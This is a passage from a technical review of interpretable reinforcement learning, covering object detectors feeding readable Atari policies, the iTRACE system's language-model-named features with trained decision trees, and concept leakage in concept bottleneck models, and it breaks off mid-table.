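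Masks can also hide information the agent needs. The river in River Raid is background, so a masked agent doesn't see its banks and apparently memorises its course. When Blüml and colleagues made the river straight, the four masked agents' scores fell from about 8,000 to between 2,700 and 2,930, while the pixel agent's score fell only from 7,849 to 6,689.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks hide the maze, yet the agent with planes scored 7,188 against 3,174 for the pixel agent. In the preprint, the pixel agent scored higher, with 7,225 against 6,211, so the comparison is not clear evidence that an agent can do without the walls. After the maze changed, the planes agent's score dropped to 294, which suggests that it had memorized the old walls.

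### What follows for trees

Most of these agents were neural networks, and probably all of them were. Every object-based agent in the preprint learned with PPO, including the SCoBots, whose scores most likely come from the networks and not from trees distilled from them. The robustness to colour still carries over to trees, because it holds for any policy whose extractor gives the same numbers for both screens.

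The robustness of masks does not carry over to decision trees. A binary mask has as many numbers as the grey screen it replaces, and planes have more, so a tree would again have to search for the ball pixel by pixel. A small, readable tree needs coordinates, which failed worst of the inputs on LazyEnemy.

The trees of SCoBots and INTERPRETER both used the Pong shortcut, and the object-vector results suggest that this did not come from tree fitting alone. A network given a list of coordinates can easily learn the shortcut itself, and a tree distilled from that network then learns from actions that already follow the opponent.

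A masked network might be a better oracle for a tree on coordinates, since VIPER lets the oracle and the tree have different inputs. But the ball's height and the opponent's height are correlated in ordinary games, so CART could still split on the opponent's. The tree would also have to play LazyEnemy during distillation, with the masked network labelling those states, so that the data include cases where the two heights differ. Someone has to suspect a particular correlation before they can add games that break it.

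## A learned object detector in place of perfect coordinates

Almost every object-based agent described since VIPER got its object positions from OCAtari's memory reader. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced this reader with a neural network that finds the objects on the screen. They call the result the first SCoBot trained end to end, meaning that it gets from the screen to an action on its own, although they trained its parts one after another. They also tested perfect and detected objects with both a neural and a readable policy, so their results separate the points lost by using the detector from those lost by using the readable policy.

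The readable policy is a set of if-then rules instead of a decision tree. The two are similar, since each path from a tree's root to a leaf is a rule that joins threshold tests with "and" and ends in an action. But unlike a tree's paths, rules in a set can overlap, so one state may satisfy two rules that lead to different actions.

### Finding objects without labels

The core of the detector comes from *SPACE* by Lin, Wu and colleagues (2020). SPACE is an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. It learns to reproduce images accurately, so it needs no labels. SPACE structures the list as a description of objects by laying a grid over the image. Each cell describes at most one nearby object: whether it is present, its position and size, its depth (which object is in front when they overlap)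 and a code for its appearance. Another part of the network rebuilds the background. Grandien and colleagues shrank each screen to 128 by 128 pixels and used a 16-by-16 grid, so each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels. After training, they kept only the object encoder and read the boxes and appearance codes from it.

This training gives SPACE no information about which objects matter in the game. A copy of a Pong screen that leaves out the ball is still nearly perfect, because the ball covers so few pixels. The designer also has to set an expected box size. Lin and colleagues note that a small setting can split a large object into several boxes, and a large setting can miss small objects. No single size suits both Pong's tiny ball and its tall paddles.

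Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity*, found that SPACE had an average F-score of only 38 per cent on eight Atari games and appeared to fail on Pong. They added two training losses that use short video sequences instead of labels.

The motion loss starts from a background image made of each pixel's most common value. The method draws a box wherever a frame differs enough from this background, and the loss penalizes SPACE when its own boxes disagree with these. An object that never moves becomes part of the background, so the method always misses it. The loss therefore counts extra objects as a disagreement only when SPACE reports more than 1.25 times as many objects as there are motion boxes, or 1.5 times as many in Pong.

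The continuity loss works on the appearance codes. For every object in one frame and every object in the next, it adds the similarity of their codes, multiplied by a weight. The weight is −5 if the second object is both the nearest to the first and the most similar, because the two are then probably the same thing, and 1 otherwise. Since training makes the total small, the codes of one object in successive frames grow alike and the codes of different objects move apart. The complete loss is

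L = L_SPACE + (1 − a) · L_motion + a · w · L_continuity,

where w is a fixed weight and a lies between 0 and 1. The value of a rises as SPACE's boxes come to agree with the motion boxes, so training concentrates on finding objects before it concentrates on telling them apart.

With both losses, the detector's average F-score rose from 38 to 85 per cent. This detector, SPOC, came second to the memory reader in the OCAtari comparison.

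### From boxes to rules

Each box's appearance code must still be turned into a label such as "ball" or "paddle". Grandien and colleagues group the codes with k-means clustering, which divides points into k groups around k centres, and set k to the number of object types in the game. Each new object joins the group with the nearest centre. A simple tracker then matches each object to the closest one in the previous frame, which gives the previous positions needed to calculate speeds. The tracker can give a wrong speed for one frame when two objects cross, and can fail badly when they overlap for several frames.

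SCoBots' usual functions turn the objects into relational concepts. Each class has a fixed number of slots, which the program fills in order of distance from the player. It discards surplus objects and sets every concept that involves a missing object to zero. If the detector misses the ball, the vertical distance between ball and paddle becomes 0, the same value as for a ball level with the paddle. A rule to stay still when this distance is near zero then also applies when the ball is undetected, though it appears to describe only a level ball.

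PPO trains a neural network on these concepts, and ECLAIRE turns the network into rules. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, which uses the network's hidden layers as well as its inputs and outputs. For each hidden layer, it fits a decision tree that predicts the network's choice from the activity of that layer's units, and turns the tree into rules. One such rule might be "if unit 12 is above 0.4 and unit 30 is at most 0.1, move up", which is hard to interpret. ECLAIRE therefore checks which recorded states satisfy the rule's condition, and fits another tree that predicts from the network's inputs whether a state satisfies it. A path to "yes" in this tree might be "the ball is more than 5 pixels above the paddle and moving right", which becomes a rule for moving up. The final set combines the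 rules from all hidden layers.

Grandien and colleagues recorded 50,000 states from the network's games, with a random action a quarter of the time to add variety. They did not use VIPER's cycle of play and labelling, so the data may lack the positions that the rules' mistakes lead to. When several rules apply to a state, the agent follows the one with the highest confidence.

The system still relies on people and on OCAtari. OCAtari supplied the number of object types and a small labelled set for naming the clusters. Grandien and colleagues checked each background image by hand and wrote filters that discard boxes outside the playing area.

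### Which objects the detector gets wrong

Grandien and colleagues tested the detector and classifier together on Boxing, Pong and Skiing, using OCAtari's objects as ground truth. An object counted as found only if it was also labelled correctly. Boxing had the highest F-score. Pong scored slightly lower because the detector often missed the ball, which is the most important object for a player to see.

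The system did clearly worst on Skiing, where it correctly identified only about four of every five objects and labelled many trees as the player. Mistaking a tree for the player affects other inputs too, because the program fills its slots by distance from the player and measures many relations from there. A rule about the distance from the player to the next flag could end up using the distance from a tree. Objects in Skiing vary in appearance even within one class, which makes clustering harder. The continuity loss may add to the problem, since it also pushes apart the codes of two trees that stand close together, although the classifier has to group them together.

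No agent played Skiing with this detector, because of the game's delayed reward. The test also left out the tracker, so the F-scores don't measure errors in previous positions.

### What the detector costs and what the rules cost

The agents trained for 10 million frames, with either one or two hidden layers and either the full list of concepts or the pruned list from the SCoBots paper. For each game, the table shows the setting in which rules on detected objects scored highest, which had two hidden layers in both games. Each score is an average over five episodes, and the maximum is 100 in Boxing and 21 in Pong.

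| Policy and objects | Boxing, full list | Pong, pruned list |
|---|---|---|
| Network, ground-truth objects | 93.0 | 19.0 |
| Rules, ground-truth objects | 91.2 | 15.0 |
| Network, detected objects | 65.0 | 16.8 |
| Rules, detected objects | 51.8 | 14.4 |

In Boxing, the network scores 93.0 with ground-truth objects and 65.0 with detected ones, a drop of 28.0 points. Replacing the network with rules lowers the score by 1.8 points with ground-truth objects (93.0 to 91.2) and by 13.2 with detected objects (65.0 to 51.8). Together, the two changes lower the score by 41.2 points, 11.4 more than the sum of their separate effects.

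In Pong, the detector lowers the score by 2.2 points and the readable rules lower it by 4.0. Together they lower it by 4.6, less than the sum of the separate losses. The full system still scores 14.4, not far below the pixel agent's 16.4. In Boxing, the full system scores far below the pixel agent's 90.3.

The same calculation for all eight settings shows how far these two cases are typical.

| Setting | Detector alone | Rules alone | Sum | Both together |
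|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, full list, two layers | 28.0 | 1.8 | 29.8 | 41.2 |
| Boxing, full list, one layer | 40.2 | 19.6 | 59.8 | 87.8 |
| Boxing, pruned list, two layers | 39.0 | 11.6 | 50.6 | 41.0 |
| Boxing, pruned list, one layer | 9.0 | 1.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 |
| Pong, full list, two layers | 0.6 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 25.0 |
| Pong, full list, one layer | 11.6 | 32.8 | 44.4 | 20.2 |
| Pong, pruned list, two layers | 2.2 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
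| Pong, pruned list, one layer | 15.6 | 4.0 | 19.6 | 18.4 |

The combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses in three settings, all with the full list of concepts. That list is highly redundant. For example, it includes the distance from ball to paddle and from paddle to ball, and it applies the trajectory function to all nine pairings of three objects, including each object with itself. A network can weigh many unreliable numbers against one another, but a rule tests them one at a time, and a small error near a threshold can switch the rule on or off. This might explain why the losses compound when the list is long, but Grandien and colleagues did not test this.

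The evidence is also weak. Each agent comes from a single training run, and the scores varied a lot between the five episodes. Based on that variation alone, the extra 11.4 points in Boxing are only about one and a half times their standard error. The large drop in score from using the Boxing detector is better supported, since it is at least 28 points in three of the four Boxing settings. In the fourth, the network already scored poorly with perfect objects, so its score had less room to fall.

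Oddly, Boxing had the best F-score but lost the most from detection. The two boxers spend much of a match close together, but the tracker should hardly matter with the pruned list for Boxing, which contains no previous positions. The detector still lowered the score by 39.0 points with that list and two layers. Small position errors may explain the loss. The F-score accepts any box whose centre is close enough to the true one, but landing a punch may need more precision. A boxer also changes shape when punching, which could shift the centre of the box at that moment.

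### Policies that have never seen the detector's mistakes

The network that used detected objects was also trained on them, so it could adapt to detection errors. In the 2022 paper, Delfosse and colleagues instead trained networks on perfect positions from the game's memory, then switched them to detected positions without further training. The average score fell from 20 to −11 on Pong and from 36 to 8.4 on Boxing. With the original SPACE, which lacks the two added losses, the agents did no better than random play on either game. The best single agent with the improved detector reached only 4.8 on Pong.

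Grandien and colleagues' agents lost 2.2 points on Pong, compared with 31 for the 2022 agents, which suggests that training on the detector's output helps a lot. However, the 2022 agents also received plain coordinates and used a different learning algorithm. A tree policy fitted or checked on OCAtari's positions may therefore perform worse when a real detector is attached. The tree would be just as readable, but its thresholds would have been fitted to different numbers from those the detector supplies.

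### Why simulated noise is kinder

In the paper that introduced SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues tested imperfect detection by adding errors to OCAtari's output. They removed each object with a 5 per cent probability and added Gaussian noise, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis, to the remaining positions. Neural agents trained with this noise did about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. That includes Boxing, where Grandien and colleagues' network scored 28 points lower with the real detector.

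If new noise is added to the positions in each frame, a speed computed from two positions has an error with a standard deviation of about 4.2 pixels, as large as the ball's movement in many steps. But such errors are easy to average out, since the mean of four readings of a still object has a standard deviation of only 1.5 pixels. Missing objects also return quickly if misses are independent from frame to frame, because the chance of losing the ball for five frames in a row is then about one in three million.

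A real detector's mistakes have causes that persist from one frame to the next. If it can't detect the ball against a certain part of the screen, it will miss the ball for as long as the ball stays there. Suppose it misses the ball in 5 per cent of all frames, the same rate as in the simulation, but these are always the frames just before the ball reaches the paddle. The agent then lacks the ball's position whenever it has to act.

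A systematic error doesn't always hurt play. If a detector always places the ball three pixels too high, a policy trained on its output will learn thresholds three pixels off and play as well as before, but anyone who reads those thresholds as true distances will be misled. Errors that depend on the situation, such as a bounding box that shifts whenever a boxer throws a punch, do more damage because no fixed threshold can correct them.

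The simulation also left out several kinds of error. It included no misclassified objects, such as a tree labelled as the player, and no detections of objects that weren't there. Since OCAtari still supplied the identities, objects were also never confused between frames. False objects are probably common in practice. The improved detector's average F-score was 85 per cent, so if it missed 5 per cent of objects, nearly a quarter of its detections would be wrong.

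Delfosse and colleagues reported the noise results only for neural networks, so the results give little evidence about the trees distilled from them. If Bastani and colleagues measured position in pixels, 3 pixels is six times the smallest position error that could change the action of VIPER's Pong tree at the five states they checked. A tree might still play well with noisy inputs, because a changed action often does no harm, but the noise results don't show that it would.

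### Newer detectors

Grandien and colleagues list several ways to improve their extractor. One is YOLO, a family of neural networks trained on labelled images to detect objects, though it would supply fewer properties of each object. Another is a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's position from its past movement and combines the prediction with the new detection. It could keep track of a ball that the detector misses for a few frames, but it would not help much when the classifier mislabels a tree in the image as the player.

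General-purpose segmentation models newer than SPACE, such as Segment Anything and its successor SAM 2, can outline objects in images they were not specially trained on. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) cites SAM 2, and *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), which relies on a model that handles both images and text, cites Segment Anything. These citations do not establish that a policy gets its inputs from a segmentation model, or how many points it would lose by doing so, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed since 2024. Measuring it would take the same four scores as in Grandien and colleagues' experiment, with a newer detector and more than one training run. Each outline would also still need a name and a link to the same object in the next frame, the steps that failed in Skiing and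 that the tracker handles poorly.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses a convolutional network instead of an object detector to reduce four stacked Atari frames to 16 numbers. It then builds an interpretable policy from Shapley values, which divide the credit for each of the agent's decisions among those numbers. This makes the input small enough, but the numbers have no names, and nothing links them to objects such as the ball or the paddle. With a detector, a reader can at least check an output such as "ball at (40, 62)" against the screen.

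## Features named by a vision-language model and a tree trained directly

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, describes a system called iTRACE. It uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to identify what a player needs to know, then builds an extractor to measure those things. Grandien and colleagues' detector works in the opposite order, finding objects first and naming them afterwards. In iTRACE, a decision tree learns from the game's reward how to act on the measurements, with no oracle to imitate.

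### From names to numbers

The researchers tested iTRACE on three tasks. In Atari Skiing, the player steers downhill between pairs of poles. In BabyAI, the agent has to reach a red ball in a small grid room but sees only the part of the room in front of it. In Highway, a car changes lanes and speed to get through traffic quickly without crashing. For each task, the researchers gave ChatGPT-4o a written description and example screens, asked 50 times which features matter for the next move, and kept the most common answer.

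| Task | Features visible in one image | Features that need two images |
|---|---|---|
| Skiing | horizontal position of each pole of the next gate, the gate's vertical position, position of the closest tree, skier's horizontal position | skier's horizontal speed |
| BabyAI | position of the red ball, whether it is visible, whether the way is blocked ahead, to the left and to the right | none |
| Highway | position of the agent's car, whether there is a lane above and below, horizontal position of the car ahead and of one car in each neighbouring lane | speeds of all four cars |

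The lists contain 7, 6 and 11 features, and a reader understands every entry. But nothing has measured them yet.

iTRACE needs code to get object positions and speeds from images. Segment Anything divides each example image into segments and records their size, position and main colour. A language model labels these segments, for instance as "skier" or "decoration". Claude 3.5 Sonnet then uses the labelled examples to write a Python function that must find the skier in new images, where the segments have no labels. A second function runs the first on two images and subtracts the positions to get speeds.

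Asking the model to read the features off each screen would have been simpler. The researchers rejected this after ChatGPT-4o, shown a screen marked with a grid, placed two trees in squares that did not match their real arrangement. They attribute the error to the way such models divide an image into patches, which blurs the positions of objects that share a patch. One small test is not conclusive, and *Concept-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Limited to No Human Labels* (Ye et al., 2024) reports from an initial study that vision-language models can infer concepts directly from images with little loss in performance.

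The generated code was unreliable too, so the researchers requested 50 versions of the single-image function for each task. They discarded those that crashed or returned constant values, grouped the rest by identical output and took one from the largest group.

This code is far too slow for training. It took 308 seconds to process 128 Skiing images, about 2.4 seconds each, so a million steps of play would take four weeks. The researchers therefore ran it on recorded images and trained a convolutional network to reproduce its output, using 7,000 images for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The network processed the 128 Skiing images in 0.014 seconds, more than 20,000 times as fast. On the other two tasks, which use larger networks, it was roughly 1,100 to 3,400 times as fast.

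### A tree that learns which feature to test

The policy is an Interpretable Control Tree, or ICT, which the researchers adapted from an earlier tree for continuous control. Each node has a steepness α, a bias b and one weight for every feature. The node finds the feature k whose weight w_k is largest in absolute value, ignores the others and computes

y = σ(α(w_k · x_k − b)),

where x_k is the value of that feature and σ is the logistic function that soft trees also use. When the finished tree plays, the node only asks whether α(w_k · x_k − b) is above 0. This is an ordinary axis-parallel split. With α = 1, w_k = 4 and b = 2, for example, the node tests whether x_k is above 0.5.

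Gradient descent cannot directly adjust a choice such as "the feature with the largest weight", because a small change to one weight usually doesn't change the choice. ICT therefore uses Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to each weight and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. The strongest feature gets most of the total, but the others get a little, so the training signal reaches them and one of them can become the strongest. ICT also uses the straight-through trick, which lets the tree make yes-or-no decisions while the gradient is computed as if they were smooth. Training thus improves the same tree that later plays, which avoids the performance loss from converting a soft tree into a hard one.

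Each leaf has a small linear model for every action. The model computes a weighted sum of a few features, and the leaf turns these sums into probabilities. Suppose the skier in Skiing is at 0.40 of the screen's width and the pole is at 0.55. If a leaf computes 8 × (pole − skier) for "right", the negative of that for "left" and 0 for "do nothing", the sums are 1.2, −1.2 and 0, which give probabilities of about 72, 7 and 22 per cent.

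ChatGPT-4o's feature list for Skiing contains the positions of the skier and the poles but no distance between them, so only the linear leaves can compare them. The list in an earlier version of the paper included distances to the next gate and the nearest tree. A reader of the current decision tree has to find the steering rule in the leaf weights, which are harder to read than a test on "distance to gate" would be.

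### What the missing oracle changes

ICT optimises return directly, so there is no fidelity to measure and no second policy whose reasons might differ from the tree's. It also learns from the numbers its extractor produces, errors included, which seems to have helped Grandien and colleagues' agents on Pong.

Training a tree directly gives a weaker signal, because a reward does not identify the right action in each state as an oracle's label does. Skiing is a hard case because its reward is delayed and the researchers trained with PPO at a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces a penalty 500 steps away to less than 1 per cent of its value. If they kept the game's reward, there was very little signal for training a test near the root.

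In 2026, Kohler, Akrour and Preux blamed partial observations for the failure of reinforcement learning on simple trees. ICT avoids this problem because it has access to every feature at every step and adjusts a tree of fixed shape. However, someone has to choose that shape in advance, and a poor choice of feature at the root affects every leaf.

### How the trees scored

The researchers compared ICT with a pixel network trained by reinforcement learning, a neural network that received the same named features, an untrained ICT and random play. They also asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a decision tree directly, using if-else rules over the named features. They report that the trained ICT came close to the pixel network on all three tasks and consistently beat the neural network on the same features.

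The second result is odd because a neural network can approximate any rule the tree expresses, so if it scored lower, it must have trained badly. The tree is therefore easier to train in this setting, but the result is no evidence that a tree is the better kind of policy. The paper's conclusion also makes a weaker claim than its results section, describing the tree's performance as "on par" with that of the black-box models.

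The iTRACE paper treats its pixel network as the upper limit of performance, but that network may have been weak. In Delfosse and colleagues' experiments, a pixel agent also trained with PPO did worse than random play on Skiing. If iTRACE's network had similar trouble, coming close to its performance would mean little. The iTRACE researchers also tested each policy five times with different random seeds, which shows how much results vary with chance in the game but not how much they vary between training runs.

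The comparison with trees that the language models wrote themselves is more informative. The researchers conclude that such models cannot produce valid policies, although the same models had successfully named the features. This conclusion seems plausible to me for the models of early 2025, because general knowledge of skiing is enough to identify the poles as important, but finding the distance at which to start turning takes trial and error. None of the comparisons used features that a person had chosen, so they do not show whether ChatGPT-4o's lists were as good as an expert's.

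### How well the numbers match their names

A node that tests "position of the car ahead" is only as trustworthy as the number it receives, and in iTRACE that number passes through the generated code and then through the network that copies it. The vote on the code seems to be a safeguard. The table gives the paper's percentages as counts out of 50.

| Task | Crashed | Discarded as constant | Left | Largest group |
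|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 4 | 0 | 46 | 36 |
| BabyAI | 4 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| Highway | 0 | 45 | 5 | 2 |

For Skiing, the winning code had a majority, but for the other two tasks it agreed with only one other candidate. The researchers attribute the low agreement mainly to candidates that scaled relative distances differently, so some of the losing code may have been equally correct. Even high agreement would be weak evidence of correctness, because all 50 candidates came from one model with one prompt, and a mistake that this model tends to make can appear in enough candidates to win the vote.

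The rule against constant values is risky because it assumes that every feature varies across the sample. In Highway, the network's error on both coordinates of the agent's car is zero to four decimal places, as we would expect if the view follows the car and its place on the screen never changes. Correct code would then return constants for these features, and the rule might reject it. A speed computed by subtracting two such positions would always be zero, though a node could still be labelled "speed of the agent's car".

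The researchers scored the network against the code's output rather than the true state of the game. If the code mistakes a piece of decoration for the skier, a network that repeats the mistake gets a perfect score. They could have checked the code against the true state, because BabyAI and Highway supply full feature vectors and OCAtari reads Skiing's objects from the game's memory. They could also have used this data to train an ICT on true values and measure how much performance is lost by using the extractor, as Grandien and colleagues did.

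The errors vary between features even when measured against the generated code, which gives positions as fractions of the image. In Skiing, the mean squared error for the closest tree's horizontal position is 0.0039, which corresponds to a typical error of about ten pixels on a screen 160 pixels wide. The skier's position is off by about three pixels. These figures assume that the numbered features in the paper's error table follow the order of its feature list.

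On the same assumption, the worst feature is the position of the car directly ahead in Highway, with a mean squared error of 1.153. This makes the typical error larger than the width of the image. Two fractions between 0 and 1 can't differ by that much, so some of the values must lie outside the image, perhaps because the code uses a special number when there is no car. BabyAI uses −5 for the vertical position of a missing ball. If Highway did the same, confusing a car with an empty road in about 4 per cent of frames would account for the whole error. For a driver, that confusion is worse than placing a car slightly wrong. The paper mentions one feature with a much higher error, but the positions of cars in the neighbouring lanes are also off by roughly 15 per cent of the image's width, and the network is wrong in one frame in nineteen about whether there is a lane below.

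The special number −5 is a better marker for missing objects than the zero that SCoBots use, because a tree can tell −5 apart from any real position. In BabyAI, the tree also has a separate feature for whether the ball is visible, and one printed path shows the agent turning left to search when the ball is not visible.

The code was written from imperfect segment labels. Of three Skiing examples, one was labeled well. In another, a patch of noise was labeled as the skier and the actual skier as a fragment. In the third, decoration at the bottom of the screen was labeled as part of the skier. The researchers argue that the pipeline tolerates such errors as long as some segments are labeled correctly, because the resulting code worked across frames. The scores support this up to a point, but they don't show which features are wrong.

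The method also took more human work than the word "automated" suggests. The written description of Highway tells the model to measure lane width from the lane markings and never from the segments, an instruction that seems to have been added to fix an earlier failure. The prompt for the feature list says the relevant obstacle will most commonly be the closest one, and "closest tree" appears on the list. Each task also had its own network design. One printed prompt reverses a condition, telling the model that the single-image function should compute only the features that need two images. If the researchers sent it in that form, the error may explain some of the useless candidates.

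The pipeline also doesn't check that a list of features is complete. The Highway list has one car per neighbouring lane, so a tree that tests whether the car in the upper lane is far away has no information about a second car beside it. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, April 2026) describes choosing concepts by hand as slow, costly and without any performance guarantee, and proposes algorithms to do it. The paper frames the choice as state abstraction, which means deciding which states an agent can safely treat as the same, and a language model's vote doesn't test for that.

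### Is the result readable?

The researchers did not measure readability. They took good performance as a sign that the features are meaningful, and cited an earlier human study of similar trees. Performance is a poor measure of readability, because by that standard the pixel network would be the most readable policy in the comparison. Kohler and colleagues had criticized a group of papers in 2025 for claiming interpretability without trying to evaluate it.

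I think the trees are probably readable, since they have six to eleven named inputs and test one feature per node. But nobody can read the weights of the extractor, which computes the values the trees test. The Skiing network has about 258,000 weights, going by the layer sizes in the paper's appendix. Highway uses a main network plus three networks based on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with roughly 11 million weights.

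The generated code is a partial remedy that the paper does not use. A person can read the code, but it relies on Segment Anything, which is also a neural network. The code takes 2.4 seconds per image, so it could check the network on 1,000 Skiing screens in 40 minutes. Those screens should come from games played by the trained tree, because the researchers collected the training images before the tree existed, and a good player reaches situations that are rare in earlier games. The code could then label those screens for further training, much as VIPER's oracle does.

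### Evolving the extractor together with the tree

In an earlier paper, *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks*, Custode and Iacca (2022) tried to keep the extractor readable as well. They split the policy into a module that computes features from the screen and a decision tree that uses them to choose actions. They optimised both with evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidates, score them and build new candidates from the best. The modules evolve together, so the vision module scores well by supplying whatever features help the tree play.

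iTRACE names each feature before training a network to compute it, whereas an evolved pipeline produces numbers that a reader has to interpret afterwards. Evolution needs no language model, segment labels or description of the game. But if return alone shapes a feature, nothing ties it to an object that a person would recognise. Optimising for return can also make a named concept drift away from its name. iTRACE trains its extractor before reinforcement learning begins, so reward does not affect what "closest tree" means.

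Custode and Iacca tested their pipeline on three Atari games. It did about as well as black-box methods when the number of frames between decisions was fixed, and worse when it varied at random. This variation would hurt iTRACE's speed features. The prompt for its two-image function specifies a constant time between the images, so if that time varied, a skier moving at constant speed would appear to speed up and slow down.

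## Labelled concepts and what leaks through them

Researchers who use human labels to teach a network named concepts must choose, as iTRACE's designers did, whether to train the concepts before the decision part or together with it. Most of the evidence on how this choice affects the concepts comes from image classifiers, where a concept's value often carries more information than its name suggests, a problem called concept leakage. A decision tree can use this extra information by applying an ordinary threshold to the concept's value.

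### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, shrank one layer of an ordinary image network to one unit per concept and added a loss that pushes each unit towards the human label for its concept. The layers up to and including that one form the map g, and the rest form f. One task was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using as concepts ten quantities that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs. The other was to recognise 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

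They compared three training regimes.

| Regime | What g learns from | What f learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | concept labels | the true concepts |
| Sequential | concept labels | g's predictions, after g has finished training |
| Joint | concept labels and the answer, together with f | g's predictions while g is still changing |

Joint training minimises the answer loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ lets training alter the concepts in whatever way improves the answer, while a very large λ approaches sequential training. The weakness of independent training is that f learns from perfect concepts but then has to work with g's imperfect ones.

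On the x-rays, all three regimes did about as well as a standard network, with root mean square errors of 0.42 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 3. On the birds, the joint model misclassified 19.9 per cent of the images, compared with 17.5 per cent for the standard network and about 24 per cent for the other two regimes.

A person can also overwrite a concept that g gets wrong. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01, replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones made it slightly worse. Its f evidently relied on information in the predicted values other than the concepts themselves.

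The bottleneck did weaken one shortcut, reliance on the image background, but did not eliminate it. In another experiment, each bird species had its own kind of background during training and a different one in the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test birds, and the concept models misclassified 48 to 50 per cent.

### What a probability of 0.62 can carry

For a yes-or-no concept, g usually outputs a probability, called a soft concept. Rounding it to yes or no gives a hard concept. Suppose the concept is "ball is above paddle" and g outputs σ(d/8), where d is the ball's height in pixels above the centre of the paddle. A ball 4 pixels above gives 0.62 and a ball 20 pixels above gives 0.92. Both round to "yes", but the second is higher because the ball is further above the paddle, so g's output also measures distance.

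Suppose the paddle reaches 8 pixels above and below its centre. A tree trained on this value could move up when it exceeds 0.73, move down when it is below 0.27, and otherwise stay. The agent stays because the paddle already covers the ball, and 0.73 is the value of g at 8 pixels. A reader would probably think instead that the agent stays because it is unsure where the ball is.

This leak is fairly harmless, since distance is closely related to the concept's name. Joint training can produce a worse one. For the same ball 4 pixels above the paddle, g might output 0.66 when the opponent's paddle is high and 0.62 when it is low. Both round to "yes", so the concept's accuracy stays the same and the concept loss barely changes. A tree that tests whether the value exceeds 0.64 now responds to the opponent's position, although no input is named for it. If a designer had deleted the opponent from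 the concept list to remove the Pong shortcut, this leak would bring the shortcut back.

Rounding turns 0.62, 0.66 and 0.92 all into "yes", which removes both leaks. Rounding also leaves the tree with only two useful leaves, up and down, so the paddle keeps moving up and down around the ball's height. The designer can fix this by adding an explicit concept such as "ball is more than 8 pixels above paddle", or by giving the tree the distance itself, as SCoBots' relational concepts do.

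Leakage is easier to see in a tree than in a neural network. A hard yes-or-no concept can be useful only once on any path, because the first test settles it. If a path tests the same soft concept at two different thresholds, a reader can see that the tree is using more than the yes-or-no answer. The reader still can't tell whether the extra information is uncertainty, distance or the opponent's position.

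### How much leaks

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues retrained the x-ray models with only one of the ten concepts at a time. A single concept should predict arthritis much worse than all ten. For comparison, they also gave f the true value of the concept. The table shows the average error of the ten single-concept models next to the error with all ten concepts.

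| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concepts | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The joint model performed almost as well with one concept as with all ten. The remaining unit, labelled "bone spurs" or something similar, must have carried much of the network's own estimate of the disease. The sequential models' error was much closer to that obtained with the true concepts, though still lower in nine of the ten cases. Margeloiu and colleagues consider the performance similar and suggest that independent training may be the only method that achieves the aims of concept models.

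The small advantage of the sequential models is consistent with g's values leaking information even when g isn't trained to help with the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated such leakage with an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained g on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct label was always no. They then froze g and trained f to decide from g's two probabilities whether a digit was odd or even. The true labels are useless for this, so without leakage f would have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

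The explanation is the same as for the ball. The probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and digits of different shapes lie at different distances. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes this as projecting the data into fewer dimensions while preserving some of its structure.

Even meaningless concepts can leak information about the label. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the concepts with random yes-or-no features, each of which recorded whether a randomly weighted sum of the pixels was below some number. With 100 such features, f could tell odd digits from even ones with 92.4 per cent accuracy using soft values and 78.3 per cent using hard ones. Rounding therefore reduces the leakage, but enough arbitrary yes-or-no values still narrow down which digit is in the image. So a tree that scores well with a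 certain concept near its root is weak evidence that the concept matters for the task.

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) is more favourable to the middle regime, arguing that sequential training mitigates leakage because g learns without regard to the answer. The two results are compatible. Sequential training avoids training g to encode the answer in the concepts, which was the larger problem on the x-rays, but a soft value still carries information in its distance from the boundary.

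### The price of yes or no

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) measured how much performance is lost by using hard concepts. It tested models on the bird photographs and on a hospital task, which was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 from a patient's vital signs, with 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Concept accuracy in the table is the percentage of cases in which the model got every concept right.

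| Model | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: answer | Birds: concepts | Birds: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
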